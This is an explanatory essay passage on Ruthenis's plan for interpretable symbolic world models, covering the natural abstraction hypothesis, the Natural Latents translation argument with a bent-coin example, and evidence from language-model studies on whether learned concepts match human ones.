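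Another objection is that symbolic methods have a long record of failure. Ruthenis attributes this to the learning process, because it is hard to search through symbolic structures for the right one. The proposed process could use any method, including neural networks, as long as its output was symbolic. The distinction between the learning process and its output is reasonable, but nobody has yet built such a process for a model of the world. Ruthenis hopes to solve the problem in three to five years.

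Compression also favors short names over helpful ones. In a Python program, replacing "computer_mouse" with "q7" shortens the text without changing what the program does, so the shortest world model would have very few helpful labels. Ruthenis expects some trouble from code that is short at the expense of clarity. A reader could work out what "q7" meant from its definition, but Byrnes's question about where the labels come from would arise again.

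Ambiguity falls in one of the less developed parts of the plan. Ruthenis considers the theory of learning abstractions from suitable data well advanced. A separate subproblem, which Ruthenis calls "truesight", is to recognize which abstraction a piece of data represents in a particular instance. For example, the text on a news site's front page refers to different things on different days. The word "mouse" is a smaller example of the same problem. Ruthenis has not yet formalized a solution, and has only preliminary ideas for sorting raw data into sets from which a program could learn abstractions.

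In an earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis writes that an AI system has to translate a command into its own concepts before acting on it. If researchers knew how to translate between human concepts and the system's, Ruthenis argues, they could build that method into the system and make it interpret commands as the speaker intended.

### Whether learned concepts match human ones

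Ruthenis's plans rely on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that efficient ways of summarizing the world depend mostly on the world itself, not on who is summarizing it. If this is true, different learning systems should arrive at similar concepts, and people should be able to recognize them. For example, a system that nobody taught the concept of a mouse would still have something very close to it.

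*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which concepts are certain to translate. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Suppose two people each toss the same bent coin thousands of times, and call their results $X_1$ and $X_2$. Both get many heads, and the coin's bias, $\Lambda$, explains why. The bias has two useful properties:

- *Mediation.* For anyone who knows the bias, one set of tosses gives no further information about the other: $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
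- *Redundancy.* Either set of tosses is enough to work out the bias.

A variable with both properties is a natural latent. With a finite number of tosses, redundancy holds only approximately, but the exact case shows why such variables translate between systems. Suppose two systems make the same predictions about the tosses, and each explains them with its own natural latent, $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$. Given $\Lambda_A$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so anything calculated from $X_1$ is independent of anything calculated from $X_2$. But $\Lambda_B$ can be calculated from either one, so given $\Lambda_A$ it must be independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant. So $\Lambda_A$ determines $\Lambda_B$, and by the same argument $\Lambda_B$ determines $\Lambda_A$.

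*Natural Latents* shows that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for its guarantee. A species plausibly meets them, since a mouse's fur, teeth and DNA each reveal its species. Even when a concept meets the conditions, the two systems still have to work out which word refers to which latent. An AI system could share the human concepts of both kinds of mouse and still put the wrong one away.

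Evidence from trained networks is mixed. *Asking without Telling* (2020) extracted categories from two early language models, BERT and ELMo, without specifying what the categories should be. Some resembled familiar ones, such as whether a name belongs to a person, while others, such as a division between large and small numbers, were not among the standard labels. The later findings of WordNet's hierarchy in Gemma and LLaMA-3 also fit the hypothesis. However, all these models learned from human writing, so they may have picked up human concepts from the text rather than from the structure of the world. Systems that learned without human descriptions would be a better test.

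Ruthenis's earlier essay discusses an experiment that counts against language models having a single, well-organized world model. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then described the tower as being in Rome, but didn't mention it when the subject was Rome. Edits to facts about cheese also didn't carry over to particular cheeses, though they would in an ontology with inheritance. Ruthenis suspects that a unified model is partly there already but hidden, and partly something that only more capable systems will need. Both explanations are possible, but they make the idea very hard to refute with current models.

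On the hardest items in the WordNet test, the leading models agreed with one another more than with the lexicographers. Similar training data may explain this, but the result still shows that learned systems can converge on a reading that people don't share. Many words in instructions also depend on human conventions, and nothing in nature determines what a particular company means by "region".
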